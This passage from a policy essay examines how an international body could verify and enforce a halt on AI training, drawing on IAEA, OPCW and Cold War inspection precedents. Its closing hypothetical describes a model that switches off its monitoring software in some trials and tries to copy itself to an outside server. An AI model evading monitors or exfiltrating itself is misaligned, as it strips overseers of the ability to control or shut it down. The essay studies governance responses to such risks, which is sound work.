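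Governments could come to see a shared interest in limiting AI. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once both superpowers felt vulnerable and saw a shared interest in limits. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) finds more international agreement that loss of control is an outcome to avoid than on how likely it is. Iran could imagine being safer with a bomb, but it is hard to see how any government would be safer with a model it could not control, though one might well gamble on getting close to that point.

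When great powers have accepted intrusive inspections, they have usually inspected each other. Andersson Sundén and colleagues, working with the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, analysed 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. The parties to two-party treaties inspected each other in 95 per cent of cases, while an organisation's inspectors were used in 47 per cent of cases in treaties among many states. For example, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah.

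Andersson Sundén and colleagues still recommend a new international inspectorate for AI, modelled partly on the OPCW, because hundreds of states cannot all inspect one another. That is right for a treaty with many members, but for a halt that depends mainly on the United States and China, the US inspections at Votkinsk may be a better precedent than the OPCW. The draft by Scher and colleagues combines both approaches. The United States and China would each run their own verification, built on their intelligence services, alongside the technical body.

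Mutual inspection lasts only while both sides want it. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes how Russia stopped American inspections under the New START nuclear treaty in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February, citing Western support for Ukraine. No organisation had the power to prevent this by a vote.

Neither country seems close to accepting a halt. In September 2026, leaders and ministers signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which asked UN members to explore an institution that could verify compliance and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Crossing a threshold would trigger a meeting, much as "further serious Iranian failures" would have under a paragraph the IAEA Board adopted in 2003. But *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control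 call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the 21 countries behind the call did not include the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan or India. Russia did not sign either, so none of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, which hold vetoes, is a signatory.

According to Kornbluh, President Trump said in China that the United States opposes "anything to control" AI. Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026) reports that Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian Foreign Ministry's Diplomatic Academy thought an AI equivalent of the IAEA unlikely because the spread of AI is so hard to control. Some companies are more open to the idea. Xinhua reports that Dario Amodei, head of the American developer Anthropic, asked the Security Council for common tests for loss of control and for systems that let states check one another's commitments. In that account, he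 did not propose that a failed test should stop anyone's training.

### A finding that need not accuse anyone

A finding of non-compliance is a public judgment that a government broke its word. Governments fight such findings very hard, as South Korea did over a few small experiments. A finding that a model is too dangerous to train further need not imply that anyone did wrong, since the developer may have reported the run on time, let the testers in and followed every rule. Its government could accept the result as it would accept a failed crash test, without admitting fault.

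A finding without blame should make a halt easier to accept, but it removes only the shame. The Security Council's 2006 demand did not depend on Iran's guilt either, and Iran still resisted it. A developer ordered to stop could lose billions of dollars and its lead over competitors. If a rival country's company benefited, even a finding without blame would look like an attack to the developer's government. Stopping all comparable training runs at the same time would help more than careful wording, because no developer would fall behind.

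Blame becomes relevant again if someone ignores the halt. Once a treaty forbids a training run, a company that continues it in secret has broken a rule, and a government that hides it has deceived its treaty partners. Inspectors would then look for undeclared chips much as the IAEA looks for undeclared uranium, so the agency's experience would apply almost directly.

### Years against months

Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months. The rules for inspecting chemical weapons date from 1997 and still largely work because the weapons have barely changed. The table shows how many AI cycles would have fit into some of the older cases.

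| Case | Time taken | AI cycles in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Khan Shaykhun, attack to attribution (2017) | Almost 7 months | 0.3 to 1 |
| Iran, disclosure of Natanz to determination (2002–2005) | 37 months | 1.5 to 6 |
| Ltamenah, attack to suspension of Syria's vote (2017–2021) | 49 months | 2 to 8 |
| Iran, disclosure of Natanz to UN sanctions (2002–2006) | 52 months | 2 to 9 |
| Kafr Zeita, attack to attribution (2016–2026) | 111 months | 5 to 19 |

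Even this may make the older organisations look better than they should, because AI progress is speeding up. Kornbluh reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found Anthropic's models improving at about twice their earlier pace, mostly because AI now does more of the work. Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board, warned in late 2026 of "a meaningful risk" of an AI takeover within six to twelve months. If an international body opened a case in December 2026 and took as long as the IAEA did on Iran, it would reach a determination in January 2030, and sanctions would follow in April 2031.

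Nuclear diplomats use the term "breakout time" for the time a state needs to build a weapon once it decides to. The 2015 deal was designed to keep Iran's breakout time at about a year, to give governments time to react. Brundage thinks the equivalent for some critical changes in an AI system might be hours, minutes or even seconds, though he allows that the most dangerous activities may take months. If he is right about the shortest times, any procedure that includes a meeting of governments would be too slow, and a halt would have to come well before the danger point.

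In the Iran case, the IAEA's staff needed 15 of the 52 months and governments took the other 37 to decide what to do, so better testing would not have saved much time. In June 2025, when enough of its members wanted to act, the same IAEA Board needed only 12 days. An AI body with permanent access to large training runs would also start with most of the facts, whereas the IAEA had to reconstruct 18 years of hidden work.

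The harm from delay also depends on what continues in the meantime. The Board's 22-month delay over Iran did less harm than it might have, because Iran had suspended enrichment for much of that time. Similarly, an AI body could debate a model at length with less risk if training stopped first.

### One invented finding, two routes

Suppose a company called Orrin, in a country called Arvania, is 50 days into a 120-day training run when Arvania's AI safety institute tests a saved copy of the model. In 22 of 400 trials the model switches off the software that monitors it, and in three it tries to copy itself to an outside server. The institute concludes that Orrin might no longer be able to shut the model down by day 120, and that the model is too dangerous to train further. Orrin has broken no rule. The institute sends its finding to an international AI body to which Arvania belongs.

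If the body works like the IAEA, its Director General would report to a Board of 35 states. The Director General could weaken the finding before any government votes, by writing that the tests "raise serious concerns" rather than that training is too dangerous to continue. If the Board moved at the same pace as in June 2025, members would vote on day 62, and 18 votes would be enough if all 35 took part. But they could not find non-compliance, since nobody would have failed to comply. They would need something like the IAEA's clause for cases where the agency cannot verify that no nuclear material has been diverted, which allows the Board to report a state but does not require it to.

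Arvania could *accept* the finding by ordering Orrin to stop before the vote. Its allies could *dilute* it by proposing a voluntary one-month pause and another round of tests, as the Europeans did for Iran, which might be sensible if Orrin really stops. Arvania could also *attack* the finding by claiming that the test instructions provoked the behaviour, or that foreign experts with ties to a competitor had designed the trials. If the Board votes against Arvania but leaves the referral for later, as in 2005, the case reaches the Security Council four months later, around day 190, but Orrin finished the model on day 120. If Arvania or an ally has a veto, it can then block any action by the Council.

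If the body works like the OPCW, it avoids one of the bitterest arguments of the Syrian case, over who was responsible, because everybody knows whose model it is. The vote is harder, however, because the Executive Council needs 28 of its 41 members, so 14 governments can block the finding by abstaining, without having to defend Orrin. If the Council nevertheless adopts the finding on day 62 and gives Arvania the same 90 days that Syria got, the deadline falls on day 152, a month after the training run ends. Arvania could accept the finding and stop Orrin at once, but it could also let the run finish without missing the deadline. The Conference might then suspend Arvania's voting rights, but that took nine months in Syria's case and would not undo the training.

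Arvania could also *attack* as Syria and Russia did. It could refuse to recognise the body's right to judge a lawful training run, or withhold the saved copy so that no other institute can repeat the tests. One of its institute's evaluators might think, perhaps correctly, that the monitoring software was faulty and that the model had only reacted to error messages. If managers left this objection out of the report and it leaked, Arvania could cite the evaluator as Syria and Russia cited Brendan Whelan.

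Both routes fail because training continues while governments deliberate. If training had stopped on day 50 until the Board or the Council decided otherwise, the 14 abstentions would have kept the halt in place instead of letting Orrin finish the model. That would have been much better if the institute was right. But if the monitoring software was faulty, Orrin would have had to find 28 governments willing to say publicly that its model was safe.
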